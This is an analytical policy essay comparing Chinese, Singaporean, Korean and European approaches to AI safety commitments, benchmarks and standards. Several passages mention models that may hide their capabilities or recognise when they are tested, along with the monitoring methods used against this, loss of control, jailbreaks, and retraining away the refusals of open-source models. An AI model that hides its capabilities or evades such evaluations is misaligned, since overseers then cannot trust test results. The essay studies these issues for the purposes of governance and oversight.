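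But it published the results in a form that protects the companies. Although the makers of the 15 models are public knowledge, ChinAI notes that most of the results in the report are anonymous. The totals show that only four models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. They don't support a similar conclusion about either DeepSeek or Zhipu. DeepSeek's two models could have been among the best four or could have been the worst two, and Zhipu's four could have been the best four.

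Other results in the report are just as uneven. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it.

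A reasonable argument for anonymity is that companies may refuse to hand over a model if a bad score will be made public, and CAICT's quarterly rounds depend partly on their cooperation. The argument is much weaker for the coding test, because anyone can download an open-source model and test it without the developer's permission. Naming the two high-risk models would have let customers avoid them and other researchers repeat the work, but it might also have damaged CAICT's relations with members of its own alliance.

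Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek had all signed the 2024 commitments, but these set no limit on a model's risk, so even a high-risk rating does not show that a company broke its commitments. To learn whether the companies had red-teamed their models as promised, CAICT would have needed to request their test records and compare them with its testers' findings.

### What the coding figures measure

The percentages combine a model's willingness to help with its ability to write code that works. Both matter for misuse, and the use of non-experts makes the main figure more realistic than a count of refusals would be. But the percentages don't measure how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Some attack code is easy to find online, and a model that reproduces it adds little danger. A test of this could give the same task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with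 only a search engine, and compare their results.

Another limit is that the models are open-source, so people who download one can retrain it to remove its refusals. The rates at which the models refused malicious requests therefore show how well they resist casual users, and probably overstate the protection against skilled ones.

The test also provides little evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack by itself. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions designed a benchmark for that, PACEbench, which Concordia AI describes in the same issue. It puts models in networks of several computers with uncertain targets and real defences, where they must complete an attack from start to finish. The seven models they tested in 2025 managed some simple tasks but could not get past defences such as web application firewalls. Models have improved a great deal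 since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. Western safety frameworks describe the danger of a model that automates cyberattacks, and PACEbench is closer to that danger than a test of whether a chatbot will write malware on request.

### What "safety" means in these tests

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and officials also use it for public order and political stability. When Chinese companies promise *anquan* and a Chinese institute tests for it, a foreign reader can easily assume they mean what the Seoul signatories meant.

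The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, responded to Singer's comparison with Seoul by arguing that they mostly do not. Its evidence comes mainly from generative AI standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. The standards require developers to address 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Developers must also maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and use it to red-team their models.

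One of the main bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions. Some test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Others treat Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Ten of the 17 original signatories of the AIIA's commitments contributed to the standards. The China Media Project concludes that they probably give "safety" in the commitments much the same meaning as it has in the standards, with political security first.

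The project also asked three chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models named none and replied with set statements about the government's work to preserve the traditional cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some but added praise for official initiatives.

These trials show convincingly that the developers apply political controls, which a model needs to pass the CAC's filing process before it can legally launch. But a company that censors a model's answers about Xinjiang can also test it for malware, so the trials do not show that the developers neglect other dangers. The overlap between signatories and drafters is not strong evidence either, because large companies join many standards projects and regulators elsewhere would recognise some of the 31 risks.

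CAICT's own words support the objection better. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods to test different things. Foreign ones tend to look at frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In its January 2026 report, CAICT similarly classes its own benchmark as content safety, and cites the work of METR and of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of Western developers, as examples of testing for dangerous capabilities.

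The coding tests are the best evidence against the China Media Project's charge that "safety" means political content. They check whether a model will help a person with no expertise write malware, which is a danger by anybody's definition, and they make up a large part of the empirical work in CAICT's November report. The charge fairly describes where the benchmark began and much of what it still covers, but not everything CAICT does.

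*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how two analysts at the same Shanghai conference still disagreed in July 2026 about what AI safety meant in China. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin also found that frontier developers generally saw safety as complying with rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Paul Triolo agreed that *anquan* (which can mean "safety" or "security") had more often referred to public safety and social stability, but he thought this was beginning to change. He cited President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety and the growing number of institutions that evaluate models.

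The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing researchers. Sixth Tone, a news site in Shanghai, reported a similar shift at the conference from harmful content towards cybersecurity and autonomous agents. Its source was Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI and has an interest in the subject getting attention. Conference talk is a poor guide to what a testing programme measures, so CAICT's programme still has to be judged by the tests it publishes.

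### Where loss of control ranks

In its November report, CAICT also suggests how governments and companies should prioritize risks, based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because the harm is fairly low, but leaks are likely and the technology is already widely used. It rates loss of control over a highly advanced AI system as "medium-low" because it considers this very severe but unlikely in the near term, and it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

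An ordinary data leak therefore ranks above a possible catastrophe. This makes sense for an institute deciding what to test this year, since it can learn more from products that people already use. It is harder to defend as a general ranking of risks. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a million people means 100 expected deaths, far more than most data leaks cause. The ranking also depends on knowing how likely such events are, and CAICT conceded in its January report that the probability is hard to calculate for some of them, including the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons.

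Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November report, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them in Shanghai four months earlier. The January report mentions these risks in passing. It also mentions several ways to test a model that may be hiding what it can do. Testers can mislead the model about whether it is being tested, disguise a check for dangerous abilities as a routine task, or monitor its written reasoning. CAICT attributes these methods to Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and others, and does not report using them itself.

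Other Chinese institutions have gone further. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework with red lines in the Western sense for risks that include biological and chemical misuse, strategic deception and self-replication. A companion report assessed 18 models against those limits. The laboratory develops its own models, so it has a stake in how its competitors are judged, but its work shows that Chinese researchers can run such tests and publish the results.

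CAICT's ranking may change. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to risks involving both AI and biology. CAICT tests models largely for compliance with domestic rules, so it is likely to adjust if those rules change.

### A second benchmark from the same ministry

On 13 July 2026, another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced that it was also building a safety benchmark and invited companies and experts to help (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Applications were due the next day, which left little time for anyone not already involved.

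The centre plans to evaluate generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system many unusual inputs to find failures. Its targets include hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (attacks that bypass a model's safeguards).

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's standards also list 31 main risks, so the centre probably based its plan on them. The benchmark would then help companies meet existing rules, and the centre says it wants a standardised platform to support compliance. None of the six headings is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although "value alignment" could include loss of control, depending on whose values the testers mean.

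The centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks do not meet the complex needs of safety governance. It did not name CAICT's benchmark, but that benchmark is the most prominent in China and comes from the same ministry. CAICT had admitted in January that the industry had no agreed safety benchmark and that different institutions' results were hard to compare. A second set of tests could expose weaknesses that the first misses, particularly if both institutes test the same models and publish the scores by name. If they do not, a developer can choose the benchmark on which its model does better.

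## The case for state-linked associations

CAICT argues in its January 2026 report that no company can control the risks of AI by itself. One of its examples is the labels that companies embed in AI-generated pictures and videos. A label easily disappears when another platform compresses or edits the file, and some platforms choose not to read or keep other companies' labels. The company that added the label cannot fix this unless the others cooperate. CAICT sees a similar problem with security flaws, because each company keeps its own records of them and has its own way of reporting and repairing them.

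CAICT proposes bottom-up cooperation through shared benchmarks, voluntary commitments and exchanges of information. For example, it is building a database of AI vulnerabilities, with rules on how security firms and independent hackers report what they find. CAICT also denies that safety and growth compete. It writes that industry can grow sustainably only if a "safety core" sits inside the "flywheel" of development. If that is right, a ministry that wants growth has a reason to want safety too.

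This reasoning works best for dangers that put customers off, such as false answers and data leaks. It is weaker for a rare catastrophe, because a developer gains immediately from an early release while other people would bear most of the harm. Companies can also work on a shared problem without a state-linked body. CAICT itself cites the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have worked out a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The case for a ministry's institute therefore depends on what its connection to the state adds.

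### Signing at home

The simplest argument for state-linked associations is that an association in China can get safety commitments from Chinese developers that an international process cannot. Such commitments do little if the main developers stay out of them, and most large Chinese developers have signed at home but not abroad.

Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once it was clear that international governance would need them. Only Zhipu signed, but seven months later it and 16 others signed the AIIA's text.

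Singer does not think the low turnout necessarily showed a lack of interest. In Chinese policy, an idea needs distinctively Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy, so the government often starts a project at home before it joins a similar one abroad. In 2023 it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first AI safety summit, in Britain.

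The Chinese government's position in Seoul may also have mattered. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that China was not among the countries that agreed there to develop a network of AI safety institutes. So a Chinese company that signed the commitments was joining a process its government had only partly joined.

Chinese companies do not always refuse, however. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that two start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, later joined Zhipu as signatories, and that the summit's organisers updated the list on their website with little publicity. CAICT still counted 20 signatories in September 2025, so it seems no large Chinese developer had followed them by then.

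The main objection is that companies may have signed the AIIA's text because it was easier to sign than Seoul's, and its Chinese origin may have mattered little. The text has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. The list of signatures doesn't show which explanation is right. The AIIA could test this by offering its members a text as demanding as Seoul's and seeing who signs.

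Companies' conduct after signing is slightly more informative. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, so signing abroad had also required little of them in practice. At home, most signatories at least described some of their practices, but the AIIA accepted brief examples, while Seoul required a full safety framework. A domestic association can evidently get most of its signatories to answer an easy request, but it is not yet known how they would respond to a more demanding one.

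### Staff and access

A second argument is that CAICT should be able to check Chinese developers sooner and more cheaply than anyone else, because it already has staff who can test models and access to companies' models. A new agency would have to hire the staff and negotiate the access.

CAICT has considerable experience in testing AI systems. It has done this work since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. In 2021, its evaluation laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. The study recommended CAICT to foreign institutes as a partner for work on evaluations.

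Several experts consulted for the same study said that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since they can use their scores to show customers that their products are good. This brings CAICT a steady supply of models, but a company looking for a good score will submit a finished product. It has no commercial reason to submit an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the records of its own safety tests, which are what a reviewer of severe risks would most want to see.

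CAICT may still be able to get these things by asking. It knows the companies well, and its January report thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their guidance and support. But these relationships are useful for checking only if CAICT is willing to strain them. It has not yet shown that it is, since its most revealing test, of coding models, did not need any company's permission. The access argument therefore rests on what CAICT could do. It would be much stronger if CAICT reported even one inspection that a company would have refused to an outsider.

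### The threat of regulation

CAICT does not make the next argument itself, perhaps because an institute that describes its work as voluntary cooperation has little reason to advertise a threat. The argument has three steps:

1. A company takes a voluntary promise more seriously if it expects a binding rule or a penalty to follow when companies break it.
2. A promise made through a ministry's institute tells companies that the ministry is interested and may act.
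3. Companies therefore have more reason to keep such a promise than one they make to a private club.

Singer comes close to this in arguing that MIIT's backing gives the commitments "particular weight", since industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. The AIIA's earlier work on algorithms and deepfakes did precede regulation. Its members have also heard directly about possible laws. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a meeting of the alliance's policy and law group about a draft AI law, written by Chinese legal scholars, that would require safety assessments for "critical AI".

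The difficulty is in the second step, because the threat may concern other risks. The CAC can block a launch, and its assessment weighs political content heavily. Breaking the AIIA's commitments carries no comparable penalty. A compliance department with limited staff will work first on the tests that can stop a launch. CAICT also belongs to MIIT, not the CAC, so any threat it conveys is indirect.

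The threat could become more relevant to severe risks. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute concerned about catastrophic AI risk, quotes the speech at length.

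A Chinese developer that heard this speech would have some reason to expect binding rules on loss of control. But the speech was about global governance, and companies will watch for what regulators require. If the CAC started asking for evidence of dangerous-capability tests, companies would probably run them whether or not they had signed anything. The AIIA's commitments would then have mattered mainly before the rule, by giving companies time to prepare.

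A ministry's interest could also strengthen a company's own safety team. CAICT observes that AI safety in a large company usually belongs to one department, which struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and researchers elsewhere in the group. Other departments may be more willing to listen if the safety team can point to a signed promise and an inquiry from a ministry's institute. This effect is speculative and would be hard to see from outside, but it would not require any fine or public rebuke.

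### From a pledge to a standard

The last of the four arguments is that a weak pledge could be the first step towards a technical standard with definite requirements. Companies can try out a loosely worded pledge, discover what works and then write the results into the standard. CAICT is well placed to manage this because it collects the companies' practices, tests their products and drafts standards.

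Even a modest version of the risk-management standard that CAICT is leading would be an improvement if it replaced words such as "appropriate" and "realistic" with requirements that a reviewer could check. CAICT's report advises developers to assess a product's effects on individuals, society and the state when they first propose it, and to reassess the risks whenever the system changes significantly. Both recommendations could become such requirements, because a reviewer could ask for the assessments and check their dates.

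The argument assumes that somebody tests the pledge before it becomes a standard. Otherwise, CAICT would be standardising companies' unverified claims about what they do.

The other objection is that drafts may keep only what members accept. In March 2024, the AIIA's safety committee and Concordia AI began collecting good practices for managing frontier risks. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the topics included protection of model weights and plans like Anthropic's, which tie safety measures to risk thresholds. Although the idea was already familiar, the commitments that CAICT released nine months later had no thresholds. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies objected to them, officials did, or nobody proposed them.

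The new standard will be a good test of this objection. If the final version requires developers to set criteria for acceptable frontier risk, as CAICT already advises, the pledge will have led to something stricter than what companies signed. If it covers only job titles, training and paperwork, the members or the ministry will probably have set its limits.

### Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

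These arguments would be more convincing if similar bodies had succeeded elsewhere. CAICT gives the example of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which has closer ties to government than the AIIA does. It is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It brought 17 organisations that used generative AI together with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with a person overseeing them.

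The pilot's rules required a tester from outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application, which is stricter than what the AIIA requires for its signatories' disclosures. But some organisations and testers paired themselves up, so an organisation could in effect choose its tester. This matters little in an experiment about methods, but would matter a great deal if the result decided whether a company had kept a safety promise.

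The AI Verify Foundation promptly released a main report and 17 case studies in May 2025. One finding, according to Singapore EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This suggests that an association cannot check many companies just by giving them testing software.

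However, the pilot is a poor model for checking frontier safety commitments because its rules excluded much of what such a check would involve. Testers had to examine the whole application, such as a hospital's assistant, not just the general-purpose model underneath. They also had to focus on technical tests and leave aside compliance with procedures. Many of the Chinese companies' disclosures describe procedures, so checking them would require a compliance review.

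Singapore's later guidance has a similar focus. The foundation lists four risks covered by a voluntary starter kit for testing applications: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. A separate body, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, works on the underlying models. In November 2024, it and its American and British counterparts led a trial test of a foundation model, which Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. Singapore has therefore not asked its industry foundation to work on the underlying models, as CAICT would need to do.

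### South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association

South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) resembles CAICT more closely, because it both writes standards and tests products. Its position has a legal basis in a broadcasting statute of the Korea Communications Commission (2024), which has an article on the association in its chapter on technical standards. TTA also works for ministries, and has verified commercial drones for the defence ministry and supported the regulation of digital medical products, according to DigitalToday (2026), a Korean news site.

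In December 2023, TTA and the science ministry issued South Korea's first association standard for trustworthy AI, which built on the ministry's ethical principles and developer guides, as the law firm Shin & Kim (2023) explains. TTA has since set up a group to write standards on AI security, including model theft and prompt injection. It also runs the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT) and carries out the assessments itself, whereas the American system for electrical equipment keeps standard-writing and testing separate.

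TTA certifies both organisations' AI governance and individual AI models. DigitalToday reports that Gyeonggi Province received the first certificate for AI governance after TTA reviewed the provincial government's decision-making, use of data, organisational culture, compliance and risk management against an international standard. In July 2026 the telecoms company KT announced a certificate for a language model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. KT sells the model to businesses for customer service and office work.

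TTA therefore certifies some models as well as applications, which the Singaporean pilot did not do. But Mideum K 2.5 Pro was not a frontier model. Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, compares it with models of a similar size from Alibaba and the Korean company Naver. The article gives the model's performance scores, including about 87 percent on a test of completing tasks, but no scores from the certification, so customers learn that the model passed but very little about the standard for passing.

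TTA also started a security-testing service for AI models in July 2025. The service covers every stage from design to operation and gives customers a report of the results, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025). Such a report could be more informative than a certificate if the customer published it.

Korea's AI Basic Act goes beyond the association by placing safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), these developers may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The act's text, from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), also provides for an AI Safety Institute and, in a separate article, for state support of certification.

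KT's model is probably far below the legal threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, many times more than developers normally use for a model of that size.

The International Trade Administration, a US agency, reports that the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year from 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths. A help desk for companies operates through another industry body, the Korea Software Industry Association. Korea thus uses associations to explain rules and certify products, but a ministry oversees the developers of the largest models.

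| | CAICT and the AIIA | AI Verify Foundation | TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to government | Institute under MIIT, which runs the alliance's secretariat | Non-profit subsidiary of a regulator | Association with its own article in a broadcasting law |
| Who tests | CAICT | Outside firms, some of which the participants chose | TTA |
| What the public sees | Companies' own accounts and mostly anonymous scores | A main report and 17 case studies | Names of certificate holders, with few details of the results |
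| Frontier models | Tests models from leading Chinese developers, mainly for content and security | Applications only in the pilot | Certifies some models, but KT's is well short of the frontier |

Experience in Singapore and South Korea suggests that a body with government links can recruit companies, arrange tests and publish something useful. Neither country has given an association the job of restraining a frontier developer, as CAICT would be attempting to do, so their experience does not show that an association can do it.

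### Evidence that would strengthen the case

The best evidence for state-linked associations would be a signatory that changed or delayed a release because of an association's finding. CAICT's January report contains no such case, although it mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google strengthened safeguards when they released their most advanced models. To make a Chinese case convincing, the company or CAICT would have to say what the testers found, when the company learned of it and what the company changed before release. The finding would also have to concern a severe risk, because a delay to remove political content would only show that the CAC's rules work.

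A defender could reply that CAICT may show a developer its results privately, and the developer may repair the model without announcing it. This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether such repairs happen, so the defender needs some evidence of them, of a kind CAICT could release without naming anyone.

CAICT could use the coding test to check whether its testing makes models safer. It could test the same developers' next models with new questions of the same difficulty and publish the change in anonymous form. Better scores alone would prove little, since models might have improved anyway. But if scores rose more for developers that had received their detailed results before release than for those that had not, that would be good evidence that the testing helps.

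## The case for formal standards bodies

CAICT writes safety commitments, collects companies' accounts of how they meet those commitments, and tests the companies' models. Supporters of formal standardisation would separate these jobs. They want the rules to come from a body that has open membership, follows a written procedure, invites public comment on its drafts, and leaves testing to others.

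The main advantage of formal standards bodies is that outsiders can see how a rule got its wording. If a committee put a threshold in its public draft and dropped it from the final text, critics could ask who wanted the change. Having separate organizations write the standards and test against them also helps, because a body that does both may prefer requirements that are easy to test or that its own members can meet.

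### How ISO and IEC write a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. It came out in December 2023. An international standard normally goes through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** The committee's national members vote on whether to start, and several of them promise to send experts.
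2. **Working draft.** A working group of those experts writes a first text.
3. **Committee draft.** The national members comment, and the group revises the text until they broadly agree.
4. **Enquiry.** Every national body has twelve weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final draft.** The members vote yes or no. ISO and IEC can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
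6. **Publication.** The members review the standard at least every five years.

Agreement does not have to be unanimous. It is enough that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text.

Each national body forms its position in a committee of local companies, researchers and other interested people. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Companies also supply many of the people who run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a campaign group that studies lobbying, found that a Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42.

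### What certification to ISO/IEC 42001 proves

A company can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors read documents and interview staff to check whether the company has an AI policy, has put named people in charge of it, assesses the effects of its systems on people and society, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. A certificate shows that this management process existed and was working at the time of the audit.

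Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is a compliance review of how a company is run, not an adequacy review, so it does not show that a particular model is safe. The standard sets no test that a model must pass and no level of danger at which a company must stop. If a certified developer finds a severe risk, assesses it by its own procedure and has the responsible manager accept the result, nothing in the standard prevents the release.

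The standard's concept of risk is also poorly suited to this purpose. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, while the EU's AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The two can differ greatly in a catastrophe, when most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

### Presumption of conformity

European standards can have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write standards for AI. The AI Act states what providers of certain systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to this committee. A standard that the Commission requests for this purpose is called a harmonised standard.

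The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, shows how long each step can take:

1. The Commission requests standards. It did this in May 2023 and issued an amended request in 2025, after the act had become law.
2. A JTC 21 working group writes the draft. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
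3. A public enquiry follows. People and organisations in any member country can comment even if they do not belong to its standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation. CEN and CENELEC planned to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in late 2025.
4. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote before final approval. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026.
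5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records.

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means that if a company follows the standard, the authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show that it complies with the law in another way.

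The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. EN 18286 helps a company show that it has the quality management system required by Article 17 of the act. Other articles cover the product's accuracy and security, and meeting EN 18286 is not evidence of either. Like ISO/IEC 42001, this first European standard is mostly about how a company is run.

JTC 21 writes Europe's AI standards and leaves testing to others, but for most high-risk systems no outside laboratory does the testing. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the AI Act lets most providers assess their own systems.

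### Delay

In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC were already behind schedule on the AI Act standards, which they had planned to finish by that August (Euronews, 2025). More than three years passed between the Commission's first request and the adoption of EN 18286, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. By contrast, CAICT released the AIIA's commitments seven months after the Seoul summit.

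According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organizations' governing boards acted in October 2025 to speed up the development of standards. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed publication without a formal vote after a positive public enquiry, with the committee addressing the enquiry's comments in the next version of the standard.

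The boards called these measures exceptional and kept the public enquiry, but the measures still weakened two features that make a standards body attractive. A small group now writes some of the drafts, and a standard may come out with a serious fault that a member of the public has already pointed out.

The boards wanted the key standards available by the end of 2026. As of early December, EN 18286 appears to be the only one the Commission has cited for the AI Act.

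The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, giving late standards as one of the reasons. The main group will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others from August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A company can follow EN 18286 today, but the duty the standard helps to meet will not apply for another year.

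### Company weight on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they took part, or whose colleagues said so, and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
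| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the experts counted. The count is incomplete, since the Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, and it may over-represent people who use LinkedIn to promote their work.

The European Commission told the campaigners in January 2025 that industry still had a majority on the committee. But in its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited an unpublished survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

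The difference may come from how the consultants were classified. If they described themselves as independents in the survey, counting them the same way would lower the corporate share in the campaigners' own count to 38 percent. But consultants do not have to name their clients, which may include the same large companies. Neither figure is reliable enough to show who has a majority.

Sustained participation may matter more than a majority. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert heard people from seven countries make nearly the same point in a meeting, then learned that they all had "the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

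Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but they have no vote. The trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all their work on standards, not just AI.

The best evidence that the procedure can withstand this pressure is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. Other experts objected that it did not fit the act, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled it unsuitable. The companies did not get the standard they wanted, but the argument took up more than a year.

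Organisations representing weaker groups have also had some influence. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the start.

Outsiders still cannot follow the drafting closely. Participants promise not to reveal who said what in a meeting, and members may not pass on working documents. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho called the lack of access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue, because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

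The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. But two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work. "Open membership" is therefore only partly true of JTC 21. Anyone can comment on a finished draft, but people who want to follow changes to the text must join a national body, pay its fees and keep quiet about the other participants.

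### Little about severe risks

The AI Act's term "high-risk" can mislead readers who know the safety commitments, because it refers mainly to how people use a system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. A program that sorts job applications can be high-risk, while a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon falls under separate rules for general-purpose models.

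The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. Some of the resulting standards may help with frontier models, since good cybersecurity makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But even the complete set would not specify how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, or how much help is too much.

CEN and CENELEC also limited their ability to fill this gap. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in September 2025 they postponed every new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request until the committee had finished with the public enquiry on the requested standards. A proposal for a standard on frontier risks would have had to wait.

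Caution is reasonable because committees that work by consensus do best when specialists already agree on good practice, and specialists do not yet agree on how to test a model that may recognise that it is being tested. A premature standard could also do harm. If the Commission cited a weak test in the Official Journal, companies that passed it would be presumed to comply with the law, whatever newer research had found.

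### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

For frontier models, the EU chose a quicker route. The AI Act provides for a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft it, including Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They finished in July 2025, after about ten months.

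Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The experts published drafts for comment, as a standards body would, but no national bodies voted on them. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the chairs held workshops with model developers that other participants could not attend.

About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

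The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, signatories must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether those risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for the risks at every level of the company. Unlike the AIIA's commitments, the Code thus includes a promise to hold back a dangerous model, though the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

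On independent external evaluation, the Code starts from a firm rule. A developer must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for these risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe with regard to the risk in question.
- It has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and has found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

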